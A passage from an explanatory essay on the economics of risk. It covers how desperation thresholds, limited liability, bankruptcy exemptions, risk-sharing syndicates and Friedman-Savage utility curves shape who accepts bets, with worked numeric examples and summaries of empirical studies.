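| Lowest 5% by the subjective measure | 23.7% | 12.0% | 2.29 |

People who felt poorest were more likely than others to refuse every bet, but also twice as likely to take bad bets. On average, they chose almost exactly as many bets as everyone else, so a study that compared only averages would have missed these differences. People who were poorest by the objective measure were also much more likely to refuse every bet, but the increase in bad bets was too small to be statistically significant.

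These are percentages of monthly answers, and each person could give up to twelve. The 12% of answers that accepted bad bets are only about 29 out of 243, so a few people could have had a large effect on the figure. The statistical tests for this comparison treated each answer as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

The researchers also tested whether risk-taking followed a V shape, falling as resources declined and then rising again among the very poorest. They fitted the data in two ways, with a smooth curve and with two straight lines that met at a bend. The V appeared clearly only with the subjective measure and the two lines. Just 3.9% of answers were below the bend, where the line was 19 times steeper than above it. With the objective measure, only about 1% of answers were below the bend, too few to show whether risk-taking rose there. The smooth curves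 did not fit significantly better than a straight line with either measure.

de Courson and colleagues had planned both tests in advance and argue that two lines are better suited to a change that affects only a few people at the bottom. This is reasonable, but their method also searched for the bend that fitted the data best, and ordinary significance tests treat its position as if it had been known beforehand. A bend that was about as good a fit, with 11% of answers below it, also produced a V. It would be more convincing if another survey found a bend in the same place.

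The evidence that poorer people's answers varied more is stronger. People who said they found it "very difficult" to manage financially had 35% more variance in their answers than others. At every cutoff the researchers used in the lower half of either measure, answers varied at least 17% more among people below the cutoff than among those above it. The model also predicts that a poor person's answers will change more from month to month. This was true for the objective measure, but the relationship was not statistically significant for the subjective one.

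Confusion doesn't seem to explain these results, because people with fewer resources were no more likely to contradict themselves. De Courson and colleagues also checked whether poorer people gave more extreme answers to everything, by asking participants to choose between money now and more money in 90 days. People who felt poorest were more often extremely impatient but less often extremely patient, so their answers were not more extreme in both directions. By the objective measure, though, the poorest people were somewhat more likely than average to be extremely patient as well as extremely impatient.

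The subjective measure is also hard to interpret. A woman who fears losing her home still has one, so she may be just above the threshold. Anxiety could affect both her choices and how she judges her finances. People who like risk may also choose less secure jobs and then correctly report that they are more likely to lose them. The survey is therefore good evidence that financial insecurity goes with both extreme caution and extreme risk-taking, but much weaker evidence that falling below a threshold causes people to switch between them.

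### Could any result count against the model?

The threshold model can explain almost any relationship between money and risk if researchers don't know where the threshold is. They can conclude that poor people are above it if they avoid risk and below it if they take risks. Studies of natural disasters and civil unrest have found that some of these events make people more willing to take risks and others make them less willing. The model can fit both results, but it didn't predict which events would have which effect.

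Du Buisson de Courson acknowledges this problem and suggests results that would count against the model, such as no relationship between resources and risk-taking, or people with middling resources taking the most risk. But finding no relationship would not rule out the model, because cautious and desperate people can cancel each other out in an average, as they nearly did among those who felt poorest in the Franco-British survey. A better test would set the threshold before looking at anyone's choices, as Caballero did. For example, researchers could record when a tenant's rent is due and how much she is short, then offer her some bets that could cover the gap and some that could not.

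A threshold is hard to fix in advance because needs are partly social. Adam Smith observed that a respectable day labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. The income people think they need also rises as they earn more, but only about half as fast, according to Du Buisson de Courson. The political scientist James Scott, who studied peasants in Southeast Asia, thought "danger zone" described the boundary better than a level, according to *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?* (2023).

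A person's own money may also be a poor guide to how close she is to the threshold. Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues (2026), in *Living on the Edge*, surveyed 300 British people and interviewed 14 people in France with very low incomes. Participants often turned to friends, family or public institutions when in financial trouble. Two people with the same bank balance could therefore be on opposite sides of the threshold if only one has a sister who would lend her the rent.

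Robert Masson, who built a similar model of farmers in 1974, thought few farmers would be below the threshold because those who were would give up farming. The interviews and survey by Wolff and colleagues partly support him. Most people close to the threshold but still above it put safety first. Cheating, stealing and other risky or antisocial behaviour was rare, and appeared only when people were in severe hardship and had nobody to help them. The Franco-British survey also found more extreme caution than extreme risk-taking, even among those who felt poorest.

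Blasco (2023) counted how many basic things people in Europe could not afford, such as keeping their home warm or replacing worn-out furniture. Extra income made a large difference to the number between about half and one and a half times the median income, but little difference below or above that range. This pattern resembles the S-shaped curve, but it may not show that many people are at the bottom of it. Blasco thinks the flat part at the bottom has a simpler explanation, which is that some people who report very low incomes are living on savings or help from their families. If so, those people aren't desperate, and we can learn little from the shape of the curve about people who are.

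### Theft and harsher punishment

Theft can provide money quickly and needs no savings, so it is one of the few gambles open to a person who can't pay her rent. Bill McCarthy and John Hagan (1992) found that hunger was the best predictor of theft among homeless young people in Canada. In American cities that pay most welfare benefits at the start of the month, Fritz Foley (2011) found that crimes committed for money increased as the month went on. Foley's study is better evidence than a comparison of rich and poor neighbourhoods, because it compares the same cities at different times of the month.

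A poor neighbourhood could have a lot of theft even if most of its residents were unusually careful to obey the law. Du Buisson de Courson points out that outsiders may then distrust everyone who lives there because of a desperate minority. Residents may also treat each other differently. In the formal model in *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?*, people sometimes use violence so that thieves will rob someone else.

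*Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (Radkani and colleagues, 2023) tested the link between need and theft with about 1,000 British and American adults. Players in an online game could work alone, cooperate or steal from each other, and needed a minimum number of points to qualify for a cash bonus. They stole more when they were below the minimum, even when stealing lost them points on average. Trust was also lower in groups with more players below the minimum, because more people had experienced theft. However, the players were mostly educated and fairly well off, and all they could lose was a small bonus.

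The model implies that catching more thieves can deter a desperate person even when a larger fine would not. Suppose the woman with 10,000 has a 30% chance of borrowing the rest of her rent from a relative, or a 60% chance of stealing it without being caught. If either attempt fails, she loses her home and her utility is zero. She should steal, and raising the fine from 500 to 5,000 won't change that, because her utility would already be zero if she were caught. But if better policing cuts her chance of getting away with it to 25%, she should ask her relative.

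This matches a common finding in criminology. There is clear evidence that people commit fewer crimes when they are more likely to be caught, but little evidence that harsher punishment has the same effect. A 2021 model by de Courson and Nettle predicts that very severe punishment can increase theft by pushing people who were only temporarily desperate further below the threshold. But it also predicts much more theft if punishments become too mild, because people above the threshold would have little to fear.

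Desperation is only one possible reason why harsher sentences deter so few people. Offenders may not know the sentence, or may not think much about the later years of a long one. A person without money also probably still has something to lose, since prison would take away her freedom and separate her from her family. In the experiment by Radkani and colleagues, players were somewhat less likely to steal when the punishment was harsher, which the researchers had not expected.

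### Safety nets

If the state paid all five women's rent directly, none of them would risk her home by gambling or need to gamble to save it. Each would accept the bet if her chance of winning was above about 45%. The woman with 20,000 could then take a favourable risk, such as starting a business, and the woman with 10,000 would no longer accept a terrible one. A good safety net should therefore make some poor people bolder and others more careful.

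Comparisons between countries fit this prediction reasonably well. Fred Schroyen and Karl Ove Aarbu (2018) found that people accepted riskier hypothetical choices in countries with more extensive welfare. Of the 41 cross-national studies of welfare and crime that Matthias Rudolph and Peter Starke (2020) reviewed, 32 found less crime where welfare was more generous. But these countries differ in many other ways, and people with unstable incomes may vote for more welfare. A guaranteed income trial in Manitoba, Canada, provides more direct evidence. David Calnitsky and Pilar Gonalons-Pons (2021) found that it reduced property and violent crime.

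The design of a safety net also affects which bets people should accept. Suppose the state only makes up the shortfall for people who can't pay their rent, instead of paying everyone's. The owner of 10,000 will now keep her home and have no money left whether she declines the bet or loses it, because the state pays 5,000 towards her rent if she declines and the full 15,000 if she loses. If she wins, she will have 7,000 left, so she should still accept any chance of winning, even though her home is safe. The owner of 20,000 should now accept a chance of about 29%, when she used to require 68%.

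## What changes when someone else bears part of the loss?

Limited liability is any rule or circumstance that caps what a person can lose, so that others bear the rest. A tenant has it when the state covers whatever rent she can't pay. The best-known example is a company whose shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares but don't owe the company's debts. Bankruptcy law, a public rescue or having no money can have the same effect.

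### A floor under the loss

Suppose the law lets everyone keep their last 5,000, and creditors absorb any loss beyond that. The owner of 6,000 could now win 12,000 or lose 1,000 on the coin flip, an average of +5,500. Her creditors lose 9,000 if she loses and gain nothing if she wins, an average of −4,500. The two averages still add up to the flip's expected value of +1,000.

| Owns before the flip | Own loss | Creditors' loss | Certainty equivalent, u = ln w |
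|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | +3,487 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | +488 |
| 15,000 | 10,000 | 0 | −3,381 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 0 | −2,111 |
| 60,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 0 | +399 |

With logarithmic utility, someone who owns an amount w below 15,000 accepts the bet if 5,000 × (w + 12,000) is greater than w², which is true up to about 10,640. People who own between that amount and 60,000 refuse, and those who own more than 60,000 accept as before. The most reluctant person owns 15,000, because losing would take her down to the floor and she would bear the whole loss herself.

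This works only if the floor is above zero. If creditors could take everything, the owner of 6,000 would refuse the flip, because someone with logarithmic utility should never risk ending up with nothing.

With the floor in place, she should accept even a 15% chance of winning. At those odds, her expected gain is 950 and her creditors' expected loss is 7,650, so the flip has a total expected value of −6,700. She behaves like someone below the desperation threshold, but her utility curve is still concave everywhere. She gambles because her creditors bear part of the loss, and she would stop if the law removed the floor.

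Creditors could also charge her for the cap. To break even on a fair coin, they would need to take 9,000 when she wins. She would then win 3,000 or lose 1,000, which has a certainty equivalent of +708, so she should still accept. If her chance of winning were only 40%, they would need 13,500, which is more than the whole prize, so she should refuse. When the person who benefits from a cap pays a fair price for it, the cap works as insurance and discourages only bad bets. It can encourage bad bets when creditors set the price before they know which bet she will choose.

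### Shareholders and their lenders

Shareholders keep the gains from a risky project, while lenders bear much of the loss if it fails. The shareholders of a heavily indebted firm may therefore prefer a riskier project even when it is worth no more on average. Economists call this risk-shifting, and Michael Jensen and William Meckling described it in 1976.

Berg and Heider (2024) give an example in *Leverage and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*. An owner has 10 and borrows 70 to invest 80. A safe project returns 80, and a risky one is equally likely to return 60 or 100. If she owes 70, the safe project leaves her with 10. The risky one leaves her with 30 or nothing, an average of 15, so she chooses it.

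Lenders can work this out too. If bankruptcy uses up 10, they will recover only 50 when the project fails, so they need 90 when it succeeds to average 70. The owner then keeps 10 or nothing, an average of 5. She would be better off with the safe project and a debt of 70, but nobody will lend on those terms because she can't commit herself to choosing it, so the cap on her losses leaves her with less money.

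Banks are a more dangerous case because governments insure their depositors, who then have little reason to check what the bank is doing. A failing bank might have loans worth 97 and insured deposits of 100. If it takes no further risk, its shareholders get nothing and the insurer loses 3. If it switches to loans with a 10% chance of being worth 120 and a 90% chance of being worth 80, the shareholders expect to gain 2 and the insurer expects to lose 18. Economists call this gambling for resurrection, and many of them blame it for part of the cost of the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when regulators let insolvent lenders stay open.

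### People too poor to pay damages

Lawyers call people who cannot pay for the harm they cause "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. She may therefore take up an activity that does more harm than good, and take too little care while doing it.

For example, suppose a workshop owner with $30,000 has a 5% chance of causing a fire that does $100,000 of damage. Regular safety checks would cut the chance to 1%, and she values the effort they take at $1,400. The checks prevent $4,000 of damage on average but save her only $1,200, so she won't do them if she cares only about her average outcome. That assumes she must pay for any fire, which lawyers call strict liability. Under a negligence rule, she must pay only if she has been careless, so the checks free her from liability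 and save her $1,500 on average. That is enough for her to do them. Shavell shows that a negligence rule gives people with few assets a stronger reason to take care, although it too fails if they own too little.

Such people may also refuse fairly priced insurance, however much they dislike risk. A policy covering the full $100,000 would cost the workshop owner $5,000, of which $3,500 would cover losses that would otherwise fall on others. If she has Cramer's square-root utility, her expected utility is about 164 without the policy and 158 with it. The policy would be worth buying only if she owned more than about $51,300. But she would pay $1,500 to insure just her own $30,000.

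The law could make the workshop owner buy the full policy, and she would have to pay for the average harm she causes. But if the insurer can't see whether she does her safety checks, she has no reason to do them. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently because it feared this. Shavell also considers making employers or parent companies pay, regulating safety directly, and threatening people with prison. Each has a drawback. For example, a safety rule can make the owner take care, but it doesn't make her consider whether she should run the workshop at all.

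### When a cap encourages good risks

A cap on losses can also lead someone to take a risk that is worth taking. If the protected floor rises to 15,000, the owner of 20,000 can lose only 5,000 on the coin flip, and her certainty equivalent rises from −2,111 to +1,909. It is still +125 if she gives her creditors 5,000 of her winnings so that they break even on average. The flip is favourable overall, and she was refusing it only because she could not afford the full loss.

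American bankruptcy law provides a natural test, because owners of unincorporated businesses are personally liable for their firms' debts, and each state sets an exemption, the amount of property a bankrupt person may keep. In *Personal Bankruptcy and the Level of Entrepreneurial Activity*, Fan and White (2003) found that households were 35% more likely to own a business in states with unlimited exemptions than in states with low ones. States with generous exemptions may differ in other ways that matter to entrepreneurs, but the result is consistent with the idea that fear of ruin keeps cautious people from starting businesses.

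Lenders also respond to these exemptions. *It’s not (only) personal, it’s business* examines 70 increases between 2006 and 2018 in the exemption that protects people's homes in bankruptcy. It concludes that stronger protection reduces the credit available to small businesses, because banks expect more bankruptcies and smaller repayments. So a generous law may make a cautious person more willing to start a firm but also make it harder for her to get a bank loan.

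### Firms in trouble often play safe

Rauh (2009), in *Risk Shifting versus Risk Management*, found that the pension funds of financially weak American companies with poorly funded plans held more government debt and cash, while those of strong companies with well-funded plans held more shares. The same pattern appeared within individual companies as their finances changed. If risk-shifting were common, the weak companies should have taken more risk, because a federal insurer takes over the underfunded plans of bankrupt companies, which gives weak companies with such plans a reason to gamble on shares.

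In *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, Gilje (2015) studied 184 American oil and gas companies between 1997 and 2010. Risk-shifting means taking bigger risks when lenders bear part of the loss. This industry is a good place to look for it, because a well takes at most a few months to drill and a big discovery could save a struggling firm. Accounting rules also separate exploratory wells, 26% of which failed, from wells in proven fields, 4% of which failed. On average, firms spent 32% of their investment on exploratory wells, but that share was about a fifth lower in years when a firm was in the most indebted quarter of the sample.

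To rule out the possibility that firms borrow more because they are planning safer investments, Gilje used the unexpected collapses in energy prices in 1998 and 2008. These hit some companies harder than others with similar debts because they owned different mixes of oil and gas. The estimated probability of default rose from 3% to 44% at the hardest-hit firms and from 4% to 18% at the comparison firms. The hardest-hit firms then cut the risky share of their investment far more, by an amount equal to three quarters of the average firm's share. Total investment was similar in both groups, so the hardest-hit firms hadn't simply run out of money to drill.

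Monitoring by lenders seems to partly explain the cuts, which were concentrated in firms with bank loans, debt due soon, and strict loan conditions. None of the conditions mentioned exploration, but a firm that breaches a limit on its debts has to negotiate with its bank, which gives the bank some influence over the firm's other decisions. Managers also have careers to protect, and they can't spread their risk across many companies as shareholders can.

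A firm that expects to borrow again has a further reason to be careful. Jensen and Meckling noted that a bad reputation would make future capital more expensive. Consistent with this, *Empirical Evidence on Corporate Risk‐Shifting* found that firms' operations became riskier after they issued debt, and that the increase was larger among firms that never issued debt again and those with low credit ratings.

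Berg and Heider show that a borrower can gain from caution even if lenders don't remember her past behaviour. In their example, the owner now starts with 30 of her own money, borrows 70, and will have to borrow again next period. A safe project leaves her with 30. A risky one leaves her with 50 or 10, with equal probability, but 10 would be worth only 5 to her because, as in the earlier example, lenders would expect her to gamble. The risky project is therefore worth 27.5 on average, less than the 30 from the safe one, so she should avoid it. Once her stake has fallen to 10, she has no cheap credit left to protect and should gamble. In their review of the research, a third of studies found that more debt went with more risk, a third found that it went with less, and a third found that risk fell and then rose as debt increased.

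Perhaps most indebted firms resemble the owner of 15,000, who is close to the floor but still has plenty of her own to lose. *Risk shifting in pension investment* supports this. It finds evidence of gambling with pension money, but argues that gambling makes sense only if the firm is in distress and its plan is severely underfunded. There was less gambling in Britain, where riskier plans pay higher insurance premiums. In the United States, an analysis published by the Federal Reserve Board around 2009 concluded that premiums were too low and that taxpayers might end up bearing much of the risk.

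But this can't explain why the firms Gilje studied spent a smaller share than usual on exploration in the year before they declared bankruptcy, when their shareholders should have had the least to lose. The sample included only 16 bankruptcies, and the banks may have been making many of the decisions by then. The incentive to gamble with other people's money exists, but something usually restrains it in ordinary companies. It is most worrying where nobody has both a reason to watch and the power to intervene, as with an insured bank whose regulator ignores the risks.

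### One bet, three owners

Sharing can also solve the problem of a bet that is too big for one person, provided that everyone who bears part of the loss gets part of the gain. Pratt and Zeckhauser describe the problem of a syndicate, a group that must agree on one financial decision and divide the outcome. Robert Wilson worked out the theory of syndicates in 1968.

Suppose three people with wealth of 20,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 share the coin flip. A division is efficient if no two of them could both gain by trading, for instance by one taking more of the loss in return for more of the win. This requires the ratio between their marginal utilities to be the same after a win as after a loss. With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is 1 divided by wealth, so the ratio stays the same only if everyone's wealth changes by the same percentage. They should therefore split the flip in proportion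 to wealth. The poorest takes 1/56 of it, winning 214 or losing 179.

| Owns before the flip | Takes the whole flip alone | Takes a third | Takes a share in proportion to wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | −2,111 | 0 | +17 |
| 100,000 | +399 | +266 | +84 |
| 1,000,000 | +940 | +327 | +845 |

All three people accept a share of the flip in proportion to their wealth. The certainty equivalents of their shares add up to 946, compared with 593 if they split the flip equally. With these proportional shares, the group behaves like a single person who owns 1,120,000.

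For other utility curves, Wilson's rule uses risk tolerance, the inverse of absolute risk aversion. Each person's share of a small extra gain or loss is

her risk tolerance ÷ the sum of everyone's risk tolerance.

If the richest of the three had the more cautious curve −1/w, his risk tolerance would be 500,000 instead of 1,000,000, and the other two would take larger shares.

The rule determines how to divide the uncertainty but not who deserves the profit. The two richer people would each prefer to have the whole flip to themselves, so they might let the poorest in only if she paid for her share. Treating the group as one person also becomes harder when its members disagree about the odds. Wilson thought that such a group could act as one only if each member's payment was a fixed sum plus a fixed percentage of the total. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) showed in *The Theory of Syndicates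 and Linear Sharing Rules* that such contracts are sufficient but not necessary.

### Spreading a risk over a whole country

In 1970, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that a government should judge a public project by its expected value alone if the project's returns are unrelated to people's other income and are shared among enough taxpayers.

People who each own 20,000 and have logarithmic utility could share equally in a project a thousand times the size of the coin flip, with an even chance of gaining 12 million or losing 10 million.

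| Number of people | Each gains or loses | Worth to each | Worth to all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12,000 or 10,000 | −2,111 | −2,111,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,200 or 1,000 | +70 | +699,000 |
| 100,000 | 120 or 100 | +9.70 | +970,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 or 10 | +0.997 | +997,000 |

Splitting a risk among ten times as many people cuts each person's risk premium to about a hundredth. Since there are ten times as many premiums, their total falls to about a tenth. When a million people share the risk, the total premium is almost zero and the project is worth nearly its full expected value of 1 million.

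The condition about other income matters a great deal. A new railway that makes money only when the economy is booming is like the shopkeeper's flip that wins only in good years. Dividing the project among more people makes each person's share smaller but doesn't reduce the total harm from that bad timing. The argument works better for a project whose success depends on something other than the economy, such as the rock under a tunnel.

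### Losses that stay in one place

Sharing a financial loss among many people doesn't always spread the physical harm. If a dam bursts, it floods the people who live below it, however many others share the cost. Air pollution harms everyone who breathes it, and adding a million people to the city doesn't reduce each person's dose. A death can't be split into a million small inconveniences, although a very small chance of dying can be spread over many people.

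Suppose our three people share a win in proportion to their wealth, but a loss falls entirely on the owner of 20,000. She wins 214 or loses 10,000, which has a certainty equivalent of about −5,800. The expected value for the group is still +1,000, so an official who looked only at the total would approve. The other two could restore the proportional split by promising to pay her 9,821 if she loses. If they instead pay her in advance and add nothing after a loss, she needs about 5,500 to be as well off as without the bet.

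The people who lose from a project must actually be compensated. They are no better off just because the winners could pay them and still come out ahead, though projects are often defended on that basis. Some losses are also larger than the winners could afford to repay, and some kill the person who would be owed the money.

### Who may choose a risk that others carry?

When a person is willing to take a bet, we can usually infer that she thinks the possible gain is worth the possible loss. We can infer much less when somebody else would bear part of that loss. The owner of 6,000 accepts terrible odds under those conditions, and a millionaire can do the same by putting a risky business into a company with few assets, so the problem is no reason to trust the rich more than the poor. A rich person who pays his share can also misjudge a risk for others, because a loss he would hardly notice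 could ruin them. It seems reasonable to ask whether the people who would bear the loss would accept the bet, given what they own and what they would receive in return.

One way to get their agreement is to announce the rule beforehand. *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004) describes a "subscription model" in which a company declares its utility curve, perhaps in its charter, and people accept that curve by working for the company or buying its shares. When the decision analyst Ronald Howard interviewed top executives, he typically found risk tolerances of about a sixth of the book value of a firm's equity. A firm with equity of 60 million would then have a risk tolerance of 10 million. If that tolerance is constant, the firm would be roughly indifferent to an even chance of gaining 10 million or losing 5 million. Shareholders who dislike this can sell.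 Employees can leave less easily, and people who live next to the company's factory may bear some of the risk without having agreed to the curve.

If neighbours and other strangers all had to give permission, each of them could veto any road or power station. When the possible loss is small, shared and compensated, a vote or a decision by a public authority seems good enough. When a few people could lose their homes or their lives, the case for asking their permission, or for not taking the risk, is much stronger.

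Governments could instead restrict such risks to people who can pay for the damage. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may exclude people with few assets whose activities are worthwhile. In his earlier article, he gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage, but causes only about $100,000 on average because accidents are rare. Requiring its owner to have $2 million excludes someone who could easily pay the $100,000. Under compulsory insurance, she has to pay only the premium, and if the insurer can inspect the plant, she also has a reason to run it safely.

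## Are people in the middle the most cautious?

When the law let everyone keep their last 5,000, the poorest and the richest people accepted the coin flip and those in between refused it. The poor had little to lose, and the rich could afford to lose. This pattern may not hold generally, because the best-known theory of why people gamble implies that people in the middle are the most willing to take risks.

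In 1948 the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage tried to explain why the same person buys both insurance and lottery tickets. A utility curve that is concave throughout can explain only the insurance, and one that is convex throughout can explain only the tickets. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman’s Risky Methodology*, recounts that they listed five facts about gambling and insurance and proposed a curve that fitted them. The curve is concave at low levels of wealth, convex in the middle, and concave again at the top.

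For example, suppose each extra 1,000 is worth 3 units of utility to a person who owns less than 20,000, 1 unit between 20,000 and 60,000, 2 units between 60,000 and 100,000, and half a unit above that. A woman who owns 40,000 has a 5% chance of losing 30,000 in a fire. Insurance costs 2,000, a third more than her expected loss. Paying the premium lowers her utility by 2 units, but the risk of fire lowers it by 2.5 on average, so she insures. She can also pay 1,000 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 80 chance of a 61,000 prize. The ticket returns only about 76% of its price on average, but the chance of winning adds 1.25 units to her expected utility and the chance of losing subtracts only 0.99, so she buys it too.

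We can swap the sums in the coin flip to see who gambles at even odds. The bettor then wins 10,000 or loses 12,000, so the expected value is −1,000.

| Owns before the flip | Utility gained by winning | Utility lost by losing | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10 | 36 | Refuses |
| 40,000 | 10 | 12 | Refuses |
| 60,000 | 20 | 12 | Accepts |
| 100,000 | 5 | 24 | Refuses |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 6 | Refuses |

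Only the person in the middle accepts this bad bet. Friedman and Savage explained the convex stretch informally in terms of social status. They suggested that extra money matters more when it lifts someone into a higher class, with a new way of life, than when it only buys more of the same comforts. Buschena and Zilberman (1992) later turned this idea into a formal model in *Risk Attitudes over Wealth under Discrete Status Levels*.

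### Markowitz's objection

Harry Markowitz objected in 1952 that people in the middle don't behave this way. On the curve above, someone with 60,000 would risk 40,000 on a fair coin toss to gain only 21,000, because winning would add 42 units of utility and losing would subtract only 40. Someone with 90,000 would refuse fairly priced insurance against a 5% chance of losing 50,000. In practice, people with middling wealth rarely make such bets, and most of them insure their homes.

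Friedman and Savage had expected a different objection, that nobody consults "a wiggly utility curve before gambling or buying insurance". They replied that such a theory only has to predict what people do. That is a reasonable standard, but the reply doesn't answer Markowitz, whose examples are cases where the theory's predictions are wrong.

Economic growth is also a problem for the curve. If everyone in the example came to own more than 100,000, nobody would buy a lottery ticket again. *Status, Intertemporal Choice and Risk-Taking* (Ray and Robson, 2010) argues that a fixed curve might explain gambling in one decade but would generally fail after growth had made people much wealthier.

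Markowitz's solution was to draw the curve around a person's "customary wealth", which *Editors Introduction The Birth of Portfolio Theory* (2024) describes as specific to each individual. He asked acquaintances about small and large sums and found that they preferred a one in ten chance of a dollar to a sure ten cents, but a sure million dollars to a one in ten chance of ten million. With losses, they preferred losing ten cents for certain to a one in ten chance of losing a dollar, but a one in ten chance of losing ten million to losing a million for certain. He therefore proposed a curve that bends three times. It is convex for small gains and concave for large ones, and concave for small losses and convex for large ones.

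If Markowitz is right, a cleaner and a banker who each have their customary wealth should both enjoy a small lottery and insure against moderate losses, although the banker may consider a larger sum small. Neither people in the middle of the wealth distribution nor those at the ends would be especially cautious. But his evidence was an informal survey about imaginary money, so it supports the general shape of the curve much better than any particular bend in it.

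### Saving for something large

Other economists kept the curve with several bends but looked for its cause in people's circumstances. Bernoulli's prisoner, who needs 2,000 more ducats for his ransom, values those ducats highly because a smaller sum would not buy his freedom. Tshuva's *A Model of Indivisible Consumption Categories* applies this idea to ordinary spending. Owning a car or a house has a minimum cost, and spending less than that brings no benefit in that category. Above the minimum, extra spending has diminishing marginal utility as usual.

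In this model, a person's attitude to risk changes repeatedly as she gets richer. Just after she can afford a car, she has little to spare and should refuse a fairly priced lottery ticket. As she accumulates spare money, its other uses become less valuable, but she still can't afford the next large purchase, so a ticket becomes attractive. After she buys a house, she is cautious again. Once she can afford every large purchase she wants, her curve is concave and she stops buying tickets. Her attitude therefore depends on how close she is to her next large purchase, and two neighbours with similar wealth could easily make opposite choices about the same ticket.

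People can save or borrow instead of gambling. A woman who is 3,000 short of the price of a car and can put aside 250 a month will have it in a year, without risking anything. Martin Bailey and colleagues raised this alternative as an objection to Friedman and Savage in 1980. Roger Hartley and Lisa Farrell replied in 2002 that saving or borrowing always beats gambling only under implausible conditions. The objection is still strong for a car, but weaker for a house that would take thirty years of saving, and it hardly applies to someone who can neither save nor borrow.

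Poor access to credit can produce a convex stretch even without a large purchase. *Market Constraints as a Rationale for the Friedman-Savage Utility Function* (Appelbaum and Katz, 1981) starts with a person who is averse to risk at every level of final wealth. Her rate of return depends on how much she has to invest, because lenders want collateral and good investments often have fixed costs. If she invests A and earns a return of R(A), she ends up with A × (1 + R(A)). Over some range of A, this amount can rise at an increasing rate, and if the rate increases quickly enough, it outweighs her aversion to risk.

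Suppose that savings of up to 20,000 earn 10% over the next ten years. Above that, the return rises steadily with the amount saved, reaching 60% at 30,000 and staying there for larger amounts. A woman with 20,000 in savings and logarithmic utility can bet 10,000 on a fair coin.

| Result | Savings now | Savings in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Declines | 20,000 | 22,000 |
| Loses | 10,000 | 11,000 |
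| Wins | 30,000 | 48,000 |

With logarithmic utility, she should accept the bet because the product of its two possible outcomes, 11,000 × 48,000, is larger than 22,000 × 22,000. She should accept even if a win paid only 9,000. Someone with 100,000 would earn 60% whether she won or lost, so she should refuse any fair bet of this size. Someone with 8,000 should refuse a fair bet of 5,000, because she would earn 10% either way. As in Friedman and Savage's theory, the person who gambles is between the poor and the rich, but here better access to investments would stop her from gambling.

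### Gambling to overtake other people

People may also want money partly because it improves their position relative to others. Suppose 1,000 people have the following wealth.

| Wealth | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 20,000 to 30,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 to 40,000 | 200 |
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 400 |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 200 |
| 60,000 to 70,000 | 100 |

A man with 40,000 would overtake 400 people if he won 10,000 and fall behind 200 if he lost 10,000. Betting that amount on a fair coin flip would therefore improve his rank by 100 places on average. A woman with 50,000 would overtake 200 people or fall behind 400, so the same bet would worsen her rank by 100 places on average. If both care enough about rank, he should gamble and she should not, even if extra money has diminishing marginal utility for both.

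Robson (1992), in *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Private and Social Attitudes to Risk*, shows that a concern for rank of this kind can explain Friedman and Savage's curve. It also removes the curve's odd implication that the middle class should disappear, which arises because people in the convex stretch should keep making fair bets until they have left it if utility depends only on their own wealth. If rank matters too, the appeal of gambling also depends on how much wealth others have. Gambling becomes less attractive as wealth spreads out, so a middle class can survive.

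Everyone who moves up in rank pushes somebody else down. So in the models by Robson and by Ray and Robson, gambling can leave people worse off than if they all agreed to stop. Friedman, by contrast, argued in 1953 that inequality could be the efficient result of free choices by people who liked to gamble.

In Ray and Robson's model, gambling is also hardest to resist when people have nearly equal wealth, because a small win then moves a person ahead of a large part of the population. People who would otherwise tend towards equal wealth therefore keep recreating inequality by gambling. However, people are more willing to take risks in countries with more inequality. This is only a correlation between countries, but it is the opposite of what the model predicts.

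The prediction changes again if the lowest places are about equally bad. A man with no prospect of marriage or a respectable job loses little by falling a few more places, so he has a reason to gamble on a large improvement. According to a related theory in sociology, called middle-status conformity, people with high status can break conventions because others will accept them anyway, and people with low status can do so because others already exclude them. People in the middle are more likely to conform because they have a place they could lose.

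Damon Phillips and Ezra Zuckerman tested this theory in 2001 on Silicon Valley law firms and on stock market analysts. They looked at whether corporate law firms took on family law, which their peers looked down on, and whether analysts told investors to sell a company's shares, which could offend the company. The middle-status firms and analysts were the least likely to do these things. This is evidence that those in the middle are cautious when their reputation is at risk, but a person of middling status can still take risks with her savings.

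The shape of the utility curve can't settle the question, because people in the middle gamble if the curve is convex there, while the poorest gamble if it is flat at the bottom. If the bet is favourable, the middle can be cautious without anything unusual at the top of the curve. The rich accept the original coin flip on a simple logarithmic curve, so if something protects the poorest from further loss, only people in the middle refuse it.

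### What would older Americans risk?

The most cited evidence for a cautious middle comes from the American Health and Retirement Study. In *Preference Parameters and Behavioral Heterogeneity* (1997), Robert Barsky and colleagues analysed the answers of about 11,700 people, mostly in their fifties. The respondents imagined being their family's only earner, with a job that guaranteed their current income for life. They could swap it for an equally good job with an even chance of doubling their income for life or cutting it by a third. The interviewer then asked those who accepted whether they would still switch if the possible cut were a half, and those who refused whether they would switch if it were a fifth.

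For a person with a relative risk aversion of r, a possible cut that leaves a share x of her income is just acceptable if

2^(1−r) + x^(1−r) = 2.

If the possible cut is a third, x is 2/3 and r is 2, since ½ + 1½ = 2. A cut of a half gives r = 1, which is logarithmic utility, and a cut of a fifth gives r of about 3.76.

| Largest cut accepted | Relative risk aversion | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
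| None of the three | More than 3.76 | 65% |
| A fifth | 2 to 3.76 | 12% |
| A third | 1 to 2 | 11% |
| A half | Less than 1 | 13% |

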